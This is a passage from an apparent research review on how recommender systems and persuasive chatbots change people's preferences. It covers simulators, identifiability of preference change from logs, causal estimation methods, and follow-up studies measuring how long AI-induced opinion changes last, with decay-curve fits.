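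The simulation predicted that users would select 1.36% more artists. A live experiment with about 134,000 people suggested a fall of 0.76%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. After the launch, data from 500,000 users showed a rise of 1.17%. The simulation came closer to this figure than the experiment did, mainly because simulating another 100,000 users is easy. Even the post-launch estimate had an uncertainty range that just included zero.

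Later, the simulation ranked three versions of another policy in the same order as a large live test did, though the differences between them were well within the margins of error. It predicted a gain of 2.35% for the best version, but the live test showed 0.79%. Hsu and colleagues expect such forecasts to work only if the training data are reasonably varied and the new policy is not radically different from the old ones.

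These forecasts cover what people do in a single session, during which the model treats their musical taste as fixed. It infers that taste from what earlier users listened to in their first weeks on YouTube Music, when the service was already recommending music to them. Hsu and colleagues argue that the influence of these recommendations fades as people search and explore for themselves. To measure induced change, researchers would have to estimate that influence instead of waiting for it to fade.

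### Simulators with changing preferences

Most recommender simulators give each simulated user a fixed personality and ignore changes in preferences, according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025). Simulators that do model these changes usually use a hand-written rule. In *T-RECS* (2021), for example, each choice rotates the user's preference vector towards the chosen item.

More recent simulators learn some of their parts from data. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) starts with a choice model trained on real records. At each step, the user either takes something from the recommender's list or follows their own choice model, and the framework updates both the recommender and the choice model at regular intervals. Simulated preferences can therefore change over time, but how they change depends on the updating procedure, which need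 not resemble how people's preferences change.

*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user three hidden variables between 0 and 1, roughly for mental energy, emotional satisfaction and how well the content fits the user's self-image. Satisfaction moves 35% of the way towards a target set by the latest item, so from 0.40, with a target of 0.80, it rises to 0.54. Self-image fit follows the same rule, while mental energy rises with the item's appeal and falls with fatigue.

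Zhang and colleagues fix the transition model by hand and learn the choice model from real logs, which is almost the reverse of Carroll and colleagues, who assumed the choice model and learned the transition model. They infer which hidden states went with which real clicks by running the clicks through their own equations. They acknowledge that agreement with these states shows only internal consistency, and that the variables are not validated measures of anyone's psychology. A match between simulated and real clicks is evidence for the learned choice model, but it hardly tests the assumed rule for how people change.

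Other simulators use a language model to simulate how preferences change. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a base profile drawn from a real person's history and a second profile that the language model revises as the user receives recommendations. The transition model is then the language model's prediction of how the profile would change. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares language-model users with the results of real experiments on food recommendations. This is a useful check on engagement, but a simulator could pass it without a realistic model of how tastes change.

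One comparison with real logs suggests artificial users may change too little. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected three months of activity by 200 people on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They took all the interests a user showed over two consecutive days and measured drift as the share that appeared on only one day. If someone watches sport, food and news on Monday and sport, food and travel on Tuesday, two of the four interests appear on only one day, so the drift is 0.5. The average drift was 0.63 for the real users and 0.17 for the artificial users in an older dataset.

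That dataset was built to test long-term memory, not to simulate a video feed, so some of the gap may come from the type of data. The measure also depends on what Kuaishou showed people each day, so a user whose tastes never changed could still score highly if the feed varied.

The same logs show another problem with learning from a single feed. Chen and colleagues traced the events leading up to 180 purchases and similar decisions. In 82% of cases, the events spanned more than one part of the platform, such as search, videos and live streams. A model trained only on the video feed would miss some of these influences and could attribute their effects to the videos.

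### Large models of user response

Companies can now train much larger models on much longer logs. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 435,000 samples, each with a 150-step history, from 636 million events generated by 2.5 million users of a short-video platform. They trained a language model to predict from a user's history whether the user would like, share, save, dislike or comment on a new video. It was right 70% of the time on average, compared with 67% without this training.

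The model can also predict how the same user would respond to several different items from the same starting point, which logs don't record. The researchers used these predictions to train a small recommender for books, films and local businesses, with the predicted star rating as its reward and no penalty for changing users' preferences. The recommender outperformed much larger language models at picking the item that a user had actually preferred. It also collected the most reward in a separate ten-round simulation, but that reward came from the same model used to train it. The researchers did not test it on live users.

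To check whether their model responds to changes in preferences, the researchers replaced five-star ratings with one-star ratings for users who loved a certain category. Predicted interest in related items fell sharply. But a model that assumed fixed tastes would react the same way, because a bad rating is also evidence that the person never liked the category. A designer could use the researchers' model to compare predicted behaviour under two policies, but because it has no separate variable for preferences, the designer would also need a choice model to estimate induced preference change from that comparison.

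*AlignUSER* (2026) also trains a language model to predict the "next state" after each action, but the state is the next page of a shopping site. The model learns that clicking on a product opens its page, but it doesn't learn how the shopper changes.

### When the recommender changes instead of the user

An interaction log can easily suggest a change in preferences that may not have happened, as a field experiment on a short-video platform shows. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign in which celebrities appeared in short videos between 1 and 5 a.m. and encouraged viewers to go to bed. The platform promoted these videos to a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, this group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for weeks after the promotion ended.

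Luo and colleagues argue that many of these users had already liked celebrity content but had rarely seen any, because the recommender underestimated their interest. Clicks from the campaign corrected this estimate, and the recommender went on showing them similar videos. This would explain the effect without the videos having given people a lasting taste for celebrities or for staying up late. As evidence, the researchers report that the mix of videos in people's feeds changed after the campaign, and that the effects varied with how much of this content people had seen before. The evidence for this explanation is less direct than the evidence for the effect itself, because the experiment randomised the campaign but not the recommender's response to it. Some users may also have acquired a new taste.

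A model trained only on clicks would probably treat the whole effect as a change in preferences. The network from Carroll and colleagues also takes the slates as input, so it could in principle attribute the extra clicks to the extra celebrity videos, provided the choice model is right. But its simulations use a policy whose rules stay the same. Real recommenders keep retraining on their users' clicks, so forecasting a new one's effect on people also requires predicting how the recommender will change.

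## What interaction records can and cannot identify

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine its value. If a quantity isn't identifiable from interaction records, even a perfect log of a billion users would leave it uncertain. More clicks therefore might not have shown whether the late-night celebrity videos gave people a new taste or revealed an old one.

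### Two models that fit the same log

Suppose a system shows a user the same kind of content at every step, and the user's preference starts at 0.20. In model A, each exposure moves the preference a tenth of the way towards 0.68. In model B, each exposure moves it 6% of the way towards content at 1, while adaptation pulls it 4% of the way back to a set point of 0.20:

A: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.1(0.68 − θₜ)

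B: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.06(1 − θₜ) + 0.04(0.20 − θₜ)

Multiplying out the brackets turns both equations into θₜ₊₁ = 0.9θₜ + 0.068, so the two models predict the same path while the exposure lasts. If the exposure stops after ten steps, the preference stays where it is in model A but moves back toward 0.20 in model B.

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 (exposure stops) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
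| 20 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Without the system, the user would have stayed at 0.20 in both models. The induced change at step 30 is therefore 0.31 in model A and 0.14 in model B, and a penalty on lasting change would be more than twice as large in A. The log from the first ten steps gives no reason to prefer either model. (A penalty can allow for several models that fit, as a later section explains.)

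The models place the content at different positions, 0.68 or 1, so someone who knew its position could choose between them. But recommenders often estimate item positions from the same records they use to estimate user preferences, and Curmei and colleagues warn that changes in the users may bias those estimates.

Showing more varied content doesn't solve the problem. If an item lies at v in model B, model A can reproduce this user's path by placing it at 0.08 + 0.6v. The clicks will also match, provided the user must pick an item from each slate. The extra 0.08 raises the value of every item equally, which doesn't affect a logit choice, and a larger β compensates for the factor of 0.6.

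Comparing users can help distinguish the models. In model B, a user whose set point is 0.60 would end up at 0.84 under the same constant exposure, so for model A to fit, the same content would have to be at 0.84 for one user and 0.68 for another. This rules out model A only if both users see the same thing in the content.

The direct test is to stop the exposure and check again later. With β = 5 and a choice between an item at 1 and an item at 0, a user whose preference is still 0.51 picks the first item 93% of the time, and a user whose preference is 0.34 picks it 84% of the time. Telling these rates apart for one person would take dozens of choices, and every choice is another exposure. Dean and Morgenstern point out that recommending something in order to learn a preference also changes it.

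### Different preferences behind the same clicks

In the example, the researcher at least knew the user's preference at each step, but with real users, the researcher has to infer it from their choices. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues concede that different estimates of a user's preferences can imply the same choices, so the correct one "might be unidentifiable".

A network may predict a 50% chance that a user picks politics over sport because the user is indifferent between them, or because the data indicate a strong preference without showing which one the user prefers. A few more clicks would distinguish these two cases. But more clicks can't separate how strongly someone prefers an item from how consistently they choose it (β). A user picks the better of two items equally often whether the items differ in value by 0.2 and β = 5, or by 0.4 and β = 2.5. When someone's clicks become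 more predictable, they may care more about the content or just be paying more attention. A designer who assumes a constant β will treat both as a change in preference.

Carroll and colleagues report that this was not a problem in their experiments. Their network could only output estimates that were mixtures of bell-shaped curves around a circle, and that restriction was enough to make the estimates good. But the simulated users' preferences really were directions on a circle, and nobody knows what the right restriction would be for real people.

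### Old differences that look like new effects

People who did something in the past are often more likely to do it again. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two reasons. Doing it may have changed their preferences, or the prices and constraints they face, which economists call state dependence. Or they may have been more inclined to do it all along, which economists call heterogeneity.

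Suppose half of all users pick politics 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, and nothing they see changes this. Of those who picked politics yesterday, 82% will pick it again today, compared with 18% of the others. An analyst whose model ignored the differences between users would wrongly conclude that picking politics one day raises the chance of picking it the next by 64 percentage points.

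Heckman found a milder version of this error in data on married women's employment. Estimates that controlled poorly for differences between the women greatly overstated how much past work affected present work. With better controls, the effect was still substantial for women past their childbearing years but weak for younger women.

The usual remedy is to follow each person for a long time and give each their own starting tendency in the model. This assumes that the tendency is constant, but in Heckman's data the unmeasured differences between women faded over the years. In a recommender, a user's tastes may also drift for outside reasons. Recent clicks will then predict the next click better than old ones, even if clicking has no effect on the user.

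In a linear model, a researcher can subtract out each person's constant tendency. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) explains that this is hard in a nonlinear model such as the logit. It works out how many periods of data are needed when past choices also affect the conditions people face later, as they do with a recommender.

One test compares how often the same choices occur in different orders. If tastes are fixed and each choice is independent of the last, the sequence politics, politics, sport should be as common as sport, politics, politics. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) discusses a restriction of this kind and notes the limits of what a rejection shows. A failed test shows that the simple model is wrong, but the cause could be a real effect of past choices, random influences that last for several periods,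 or changing tastes.

Passing the test doesn't rule out an effect of past choices either. A classic urn model from probability theory shows why. Each person's choices are draws from an urn that starts with one red ball and one black one, and after each draw they put the ball back along with another of the same colour. The probability of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of red and then black is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. These probabilities, and those for sequences of any length, are the same in a population where the urns never change but the share of red balls varies evenly from 0 to 1 across people. Past choices affect later ones only in the first population, yet nobody could distinguish the two populations using logs of choices alone. An experimenter could distinguish them by assigning the colour of some people's first draw at random.

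Even proof of state dependence does not prove that preferences changed. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) notes that, in research on grocery shopping, state dependence can come from habit or from the cost of switching brands. Someone who keeps playing the same playlist may have come to like it more, or may not want to spend time making another.

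### When the system chooses the exposure

Recommenders make these problems worse because they use past behaviour to decide what people see. If an election makes someone more interested in politics, they click on political stories, and the recommender shows them more of these. Their interest keeps rising as the election gets closer, so the log shows heavy exposure followed by growing interest, even if the recommendations had no effect.

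*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes one user who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system first recommends drama to both. Both rate it highly, so the system keeps recommending drama and infers that they have the same tastes. A researcher who later sees only drama in both logs might mistake the narrow recommendations for a narrowing of the users' tastes.

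Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, prove that under certain conditions, average ratings remain misleading no matter how many users provide them. The top-ranked item attracts people who don't especially like that kind of item, while only enthusiasts choose the lower-ranked ones. This lowers the best item's average rating relative to the others.

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover the ratings people would have given without a recommender from a table of their actual ratings. They call this impossible without strong assumptions, because any rating could be due to the system. They assume, among other things, a particular formula for how the recommender works and a limit on its influence, so that users' own preferences dominate. With these assumptions, they can recover the original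 ratings, up to a scaling factor, from a single snapshot. A designer can't use this method to find out whether a system has a large influence, because the method assumes that it doesn't.

Logs also omit some of what people see. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news service, compares the stated preferences of 698 users with their clicks and makes no causal claims. The logged exposure only partially explained the clicks and did not include everything these users had seen. Their profiles recorded their current preferences but not when those preferences had changed, so the audit could not show whether a change came before or after the exposure.

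### Fluctuation without any influence

People's answers also vary when no system is trying to influence them. In the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, people departed from their usual answers 6 to 20% of the time. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time. A researcher who asked the question once before and once after a conversation with a chatbot could mistake all of this variation for the chatbot's influence.

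Keswani and colleagues divided the 404 participants into four groups, based on whether their answers to repeated questions were stable and whether the weights they gave to factors such as waiting time were stable. They estimated these weights by fitting decision models to each session. The 147 people who were stable in both respects came to rely more on whatever they considered most important. The 153 who were unstable in both respects kept using many factors but changed the weights substantially.

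These patterns have more than one explanation. People who simplify their rule over time may have worked out what they care about, or they may be tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell why an individual changed, even from choices collected over several sessions, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

The changes also made answers harder to predict. AI models, each trained on one participant's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. For the least stable group, errors also tended to grow with time after training.

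### Adjusting for the recommender's choices

Some of these problems can be partly corrected. Krauth and colleagues correct for the feedback loop by giving each rating a weight based on how likely the recommender was to show that item, given its predictions at the time. This works because, in their model, past ratings affect new recommendations only through those predictions. The company running the recommender knows the predictions, so it can make the correction without knowing everything about the user.

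In simulations, the adjustment improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did. The adjustment identifies the effect of a recommendation on a rating if the recommender's probabilities are right and nothing outside the model influences both the recommendation and the rating. But the model assumes that each user has a single set of true preferences that affects all of their ratings and never changes, so the method can't identify lasting effects on preferences.

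### Using the randomness in the system

Chatbots and recommenders usually choose what to show partly at random, so the same user could have seen something else. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show how to use this randomness. In their method, the company logs, for each interaction, one item that the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was relative to the one it did show.

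Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about homework and 100 ask about relationships. Whatever reply they get, 80% of the homework group and 40% of the relationship group continue the conversation. The chatbot drafts two replies to each question and sends one at random. For 60 of the homework questions both drafts are factual, and for 60 of the relationship questions both are sympathetic. For the other 40 questions in each group, one draft is factual and the other is sympathetic.

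On average, 80 of the 100 people who receive a factual reply asked about homework, so 72% of the 100 continue. Only 48% of those who receive a sympathetic reply continue, so factual replies appear to raise engagement by 24 percentage points. But if a researcher looks only at questions with one draft of each kind, 60% of people continue after either reply, and the apparent effect disappears. The researcher doesn't need to know what anyone asked about, because chance alone decided which draft each person saw. If one draft was more likely to be shown than the other, weights can correct for this.

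The estimate includes the effects of anything that tends to come with the feature. If factual replies also tend to be longer, the estimate combines the effects of facts and length. This combined estimate is useful to a company deciding whether to make its chatbot more factual, but less useful to a psychologist who wants to know the effect of facts alone.

The method identifies effects on the outcome the company records, usually a choice such as clicking or continuing. If researchers surveyed the same users a month later, they could in principle estimate the lasting effect of a single reply on preferences, though it would probably be too small to detect. Setting a penalty requires estimating the combined effect of hundreds of replies, each of which may depend on earlier ones, and Athey and colleagues do not address this dependence. They also compare two replies from the same system, so the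 method does not estimate how users would differ without the system.

### Experiments on a large platform

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a choice model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American Netflix users. In the model, a title's value to a user depends on how well it matches their current preferences, with a bonus if Netflix recommends it. A neural network calculates those preferences from everything the user has watched so far.

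The researchers estimate the bonus using the random exploration in Netflix's recommendations. They assume that if the recommender has the same information about two users, any difference in what it shows them is as good as random. They then tested the model in a five-week experiment in which each of eight groups of about a million users saw more of one category of title, such as films, and less of the others. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead of the less prominent titles correlated at 0.86 with what they watched.

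By these estimates, a raw comparison would greatly overstate how much a recommendation affects an average user. Users who receive a recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. According to the model, 51% of this gap reflects their existing tastes, 42% arises because Netflix picks people on whom the recommendation has an unusually large effect, and only 7% is the effect it would have on an average user. The model also predicts that random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues use as their baseline, would reduce engagement by 16%.

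This is good evidence about choices, but it doesn't isolate lasting changes in preferences. In the model, a user's preferences depend only on their viewing history. If someone watches a horror film, their estimated taste for horror may rise because the film changed their taste or because watching it revealed a taste they already had. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences develop than in separating these explanations. The experiment tested what people watched while Netflix was altering the recommendations, not whether their tastes were still different afterwards.

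### Switching exposure off

In 2023, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative opinions on several current issues, but those who switched the other way showed no comparable change.

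This result fits something like model A, in which a preference stays where the exposure left it. It also fits model B if people kept seeing much of the content that had raised the preference. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), who ran the experiment, found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and that people kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off. Turning off the algorithm therefore did not fully end the exposure.

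The experiment identifies the average effect of changing the feed on both opinions and behaviour, because the researchers assigned feeds at random and surveyed people. To find out whether opinions would last without the content, they would also have had to remove the accounts that users followed because of the algorithm. Seven weeks may be too short to see opinions slowly return to what they were before.

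Another approach is to show both groups the same content once the experiment ends. If they still respond differently, the difference must come from the users, not the content. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied a change of this general kind at Google, where people learned to ignore its search ads or pay more attention to them. Such a test can identify a lasting effect on choices, but people who ignore ads may have changed their beliefs about how useful ads are rather than what they want.

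### Asking people more than once

Surveys can separate a change in preferences from a change in what the system shows, because researchers can ask everyone the same questions regardless of what is in their feeds. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* suggests asking respondents how likely they would be to make each choice. A single answer can then distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, which would otherwise take many clicks. Schmit and Riquelme suggest asking how an item compared with the user's expectations, which would remove the bias in their model. They did not test this on people, and it would not work on platforms that record only clicks.

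Measuring change with repeated surveys requires assuming that people understand the questions the same way each time and that those who drop out are similar to those who stay. The second assumption can matter a lot. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Surveys alone also don't show what caused a change. If people are randomly assigned to an exposure and surveyed again after it stops, the surveys can identify its average lasting effect on their reported preferences.

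Penalizing a system for the change it induces in one user requires an estimate of that user's change, not just the average change. Suppose that in an experiment, half the people end up at 0.20 and half at 0.80, both in the group that used the system and in the group that didn't. The system may have changed nobody, or it may have moved everyone from one value to the other. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes quantities that depend on what would have happened to a particular user as hard, if not impossible, to obtain in practice. Measuring each person's preferences beforehand would help, because a model could use them to predict where that person would have ended up without the system. The experiment can check these predictions on average, but not for any one person.

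## How long changes made by conversations with AI last

In several experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a persuasive chatbot or to a control group, then surveyed them immediately afterwards and again weeks or months later. Retention is the later effect divided by the immediate one, both measured relative to the control group. If support for a policy is 10 points higher than in the control group right after the conversation and 4 points higher a month later, retention is 40%. A transition model needs figures like this to predict how quickly someone returns to their baseline once a system stops trying to persuade them.

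In all of these experiments, researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, and the participants had volunteered for a study. The results may not carry over to everyday conversations with an assistant designed to be helpful.

### The early follow-ups

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with 2,190 people, each about a conspiracy theory that person believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. This was an early sign that a short conversation with a chatbot could have a lasting effect, but in later studies of political opinions, the effects faded much more.

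The largest of these is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which had almost 77,000 participants across three experiments. British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also surveyed people a month later. The table shows the effects of talking to GPT-4o and of reading a 200-word persuasive message that it wrote, in points relative to the control group.

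| Treatment | Immediately | One month later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten selected issues | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Conversation, a much wider set of issues | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| Written message, ten selected issues | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

These estimates use only people who answered both times, so the fall can't come from a change in who was answering. The fall could still be unrepresentative if people who returned kept more or less of their change in opinion than people who didn't.

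The conversation's advantage over the written message shrank from 2.75 points immediately afterwards to 0.17 a month later. The drop was statistically significant, but the one-month estimates are too imprecise to show that the advantage had completely gone. A designer who measured only immediate effects would conclude that the conversation was 45% more persuasive than the text, and would probably base the penalties on that difference even though little of it lasted.

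### Measuring retention in an election study

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change Americans' preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 people took part, in conversations of about six minutes. On a 100-point scale, Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one. The study had no neutral group, so its main comparison is between the two chatbots.

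More than a month later, 84% of participants answered again. Lin and colleagues report that slightly over a third of the effect remained, but this figure is a regression coefficient, not retention in the sense used above. They used each person's change immediately after the conversation to predict their change by the follow-up, adjusting for where they started. The coefficient was 0.34, meaning that if two people started at the same point and one moved 10 points further at first, that person was on average about 3.4 points further along at the follow-up.

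The direct comparison between the two chatbots gave a retention of 26%, and the remaining effect was not significantly different from zero. Lin and colleagues use simulations to argue that their method detects persistence better when the surviving effect is small. But their simulations include no random error in the first two ratings. Suppose that a chatbot changes nobody, that people's true preferences account for 90% of the variation in ratings, and that the rest is fresh random error each time. The coefficient would then be 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, even though there was no effect to retain, because someone's second rating would still help to predict their third.

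The errors in Lin and colleagues' data are probably not independent from one rating to the next, since people can remember a rating they gave a few minutes earlier. That would make the problem smaller, but nobody can tell by how much from the coefficient alone.

The results for voting intentions also show how noisy these estimates are. By the coefficient method, about 50% of the change in people's probability of voting for Harris persisted, and 63% of the change for Trump. In the direct comparison, the effect for Harris fell from 3.06 percentage points to 2.97 at the follow-up, and the effect for Trump fell from 2.22 to 0.04. If these figures were accurate, nearly all of one effect lasted and almost none of the other, which is not very plausible for two answers to the same question.

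Lin and colleagues also made the conservative assumption that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original opinion. This lowered the coefficient from 0.34 to 0.25. Costello and colleagues had used the same check, which is useful in any study where people drop out.

### Ten months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up so far. It compared AI models with human persuaders, who included ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the three experiments on political attitudes, 4,055 people had typed conversations about ten British policy issues, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and all had instructions to persuade by giving information. A control group chatted with an AI about something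 non-political. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, and 2,782 people, or about 69%, rated the same issues again. The median interval was ten months, but only five in one of the three experiments. The table shows effects relative to the control group among those who returned, with 95% confidence intervals for the later estimates.

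| Persuader | Immediately | At follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had therefore disappeared, but the rest was still detectable. That is impressive for a single 15-minute conversation most of a year earlier, though the remaining effect is small on a 100-point scale and its confidence interval is wide. Dividing the ends of the interval by the initial effect of 12.9 points gives a retention of 3% to 26%.

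Dropout could have made the effect look more durable than it was. Participants returned at similar rates in the AI and human conditions, and the AI's lead over humans remained after the researchers corrected for dropout. If the participants who didn't return had kept none of the effect, average retention would be about 10% instead of 14%. The researchers preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up.

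The AI's lead over human persuaders fell from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). This comparison is more precise than either comparison with the control group, and it gives fairly good evidence that the AI had the larger lasting effect. There is much less evidence that people retained a larger share of the AI's effect than of the human persuaders', for which the interval includes anything from no retention to 26%.

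The elaboration likelihood model links less careful thought to faster fading, which gives a reason to expect AI persuasion to fade faster than human persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, and in one experiment it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so people had little time to think about each claim. The researchers point out that they did not see faster fading, but their data can't rule it out, because they did not randomly vary how carefully people thought and then follow up with them.

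Some of the immediate effect may not have been a change of mind. Participants could have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear, or had the arguments fresh in their memory when they answered. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way, but that is convincing only for the 1.9 points that remained of the original 12.9. If 3 of the 11 points that faded came from people trying to please the researchers, the real effect was 9.9 points, and 19% of it remained. A transition model fitted to the raw figures would then overestimate how much people changed and how quickly they changed back.

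In a fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, people who talked to an AI gave an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group did. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence. Around four and a half months later, participants got another £1 and could donate from it again. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to an estimated 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. So the lead had shrunk by at least about two-thirds, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether any of it remained.

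### Moral judgments that didn't fade

Some changes seem not to fade in the short run. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a neutral chatbot. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again after 14 to 16 days.

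When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among these 47 people fell immediately from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 people, the average rose immediately from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over time, but neither change during those two weeks was statistically significant.

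For the lenient ratings, the growth also disappears after adjusting for the control condition. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot fell by 0.03 points at first and by 0.20 points by the follow-up. Subtracting these changes gives an effect of 0.47 points both times, or a retention of 100%. The effect on the strict ratings still grows after this adjustment, from 1.25 to 1.52 points, but 26 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

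The experiment's design could also make chance movements in ratings look like an effect of the chatbot. The chatbot argued for a lower rating if the person had started above the middle of the scale and for a higher one if they had started below it. High and low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, because some of them were high or low by chance. The control condition averaged high and low ratings together, so these movements could cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

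Immediately after the conversations, people had also somewhat changed their views on a closely related question, how severely to punish the wrongdoers, but this overall effect was gone after two weeks. The chatbot had been told to target ratings of immorality, not punishment, so changes may last longer when the conversation directly addresses the judgment being measured. The difference could also be due to chance, given the small sample.

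### Fitting a decay curve

The simplest decay curve is a single exponential, in which people lose the same share of the remaining change every month. Hedonic adaptation works this way, and so does the Friedkin-Johnsen model once the content goes back to normal. The two figures for conversations from 2025 have a midpoint of 39% remaining after one month. At that rate, 0.39¹⁰, or about 0.008%, would remain after ten months. A change of 12.9 points would have shrunk to a thousandth of a point, but Hackenburg and colleagues observed 1.9 points.

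Working backwards from the ten-month result gives the same conflict. If the effect faded exponentially at a constant rate and 14% remained after ten months, 82% would have remained after one month, about twice what the 2025 experiment found. Sampling error doesn't explain the difference. Even the bottom of the ten-month interval, 0.4 points, would require about 71% to remain after one month, and the 2025 intervals go no higher than about 51%. So either the effects in the later study faded much more slowly from the start, or fading slows down over time.

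A curve with a lasting part and a fading part can match both figures:

r(t) = L + (1 − L)kᵗ

Here r(t) is retention after t months, L is the share of the immediate change that never fades, and k is the share of the rest that remains after each month. With L = 0.14 and k = 0.29, retention is 39% after one month and 14% after ten. The part that fades halves about every 17 days. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the conversation would have moved the person's anchor by 14% of the immediate change, and the other 86% would be a temporary departure from the new anchor.

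But a model with two adjustable parameters can always fit two points, so the match is not evidence that any part of the change is permanent. A power law, in which the change fades more and more slowly but never stops fading, fits equally well. Here the power law is r(t) = 0.39 × t^(−0.445), which only makes sense after the first few days. The forecasts compare as follows.

| Months since the conversation | Single exponential | Lasting part plus fading part | Power law |
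|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 3 | 6% | 16% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 24 | 0% | 14% | 9% |

A follow-up at three months would help choose between the last two curves. For a 12.9-point effect, they differ by only one point at that time, so a study would need roughly four times as many people as the 2026 follow-up to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Following the same people throughout would also be better. The one-month and ten-month figures come from experiments with different models, instructions and issues, and the later conversations were longer and more persuasive, so the two figures may not show how a single effect changes over time. However, asking the same people about an issue again could remind them of the conversation.

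Even a perfect average curve would not show what happens to each person. An average retention of 14% could mean that everyone keeps 14% of their change, or that 14% of people keep all of it while the rest return to their old opinion. If each person's change decays exponentially but at a different rate, the average also fades quickly at first and slowly later. These possibilities have the same average retention but imply very different penalties for individual users.

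The subject of the conversation also seems to matter. The curve with a lasting part would leave 21% of the change after two months, but Costello and colleagues found no fading by then. Conspiracy theories may be different because they depend on factual claims. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false may never hear a good reply, while someone persuaded about tax policy will soon hear the other side again. This explanation would fit Bayesian updating, but none of these experiments tested it.

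The moral judgments are a weaker exception. The same curve predicts that 63% of an effect remains after two weeks, which would have reduced Teng and colleagues' 0.47-point effect on the lenient ratings to 0.30 points. With 47 people and a standard deviation of 1.2 points in the follow-up ratings, the experiment could easily have missed a decline of that size.

### What the curve changes in a penalty

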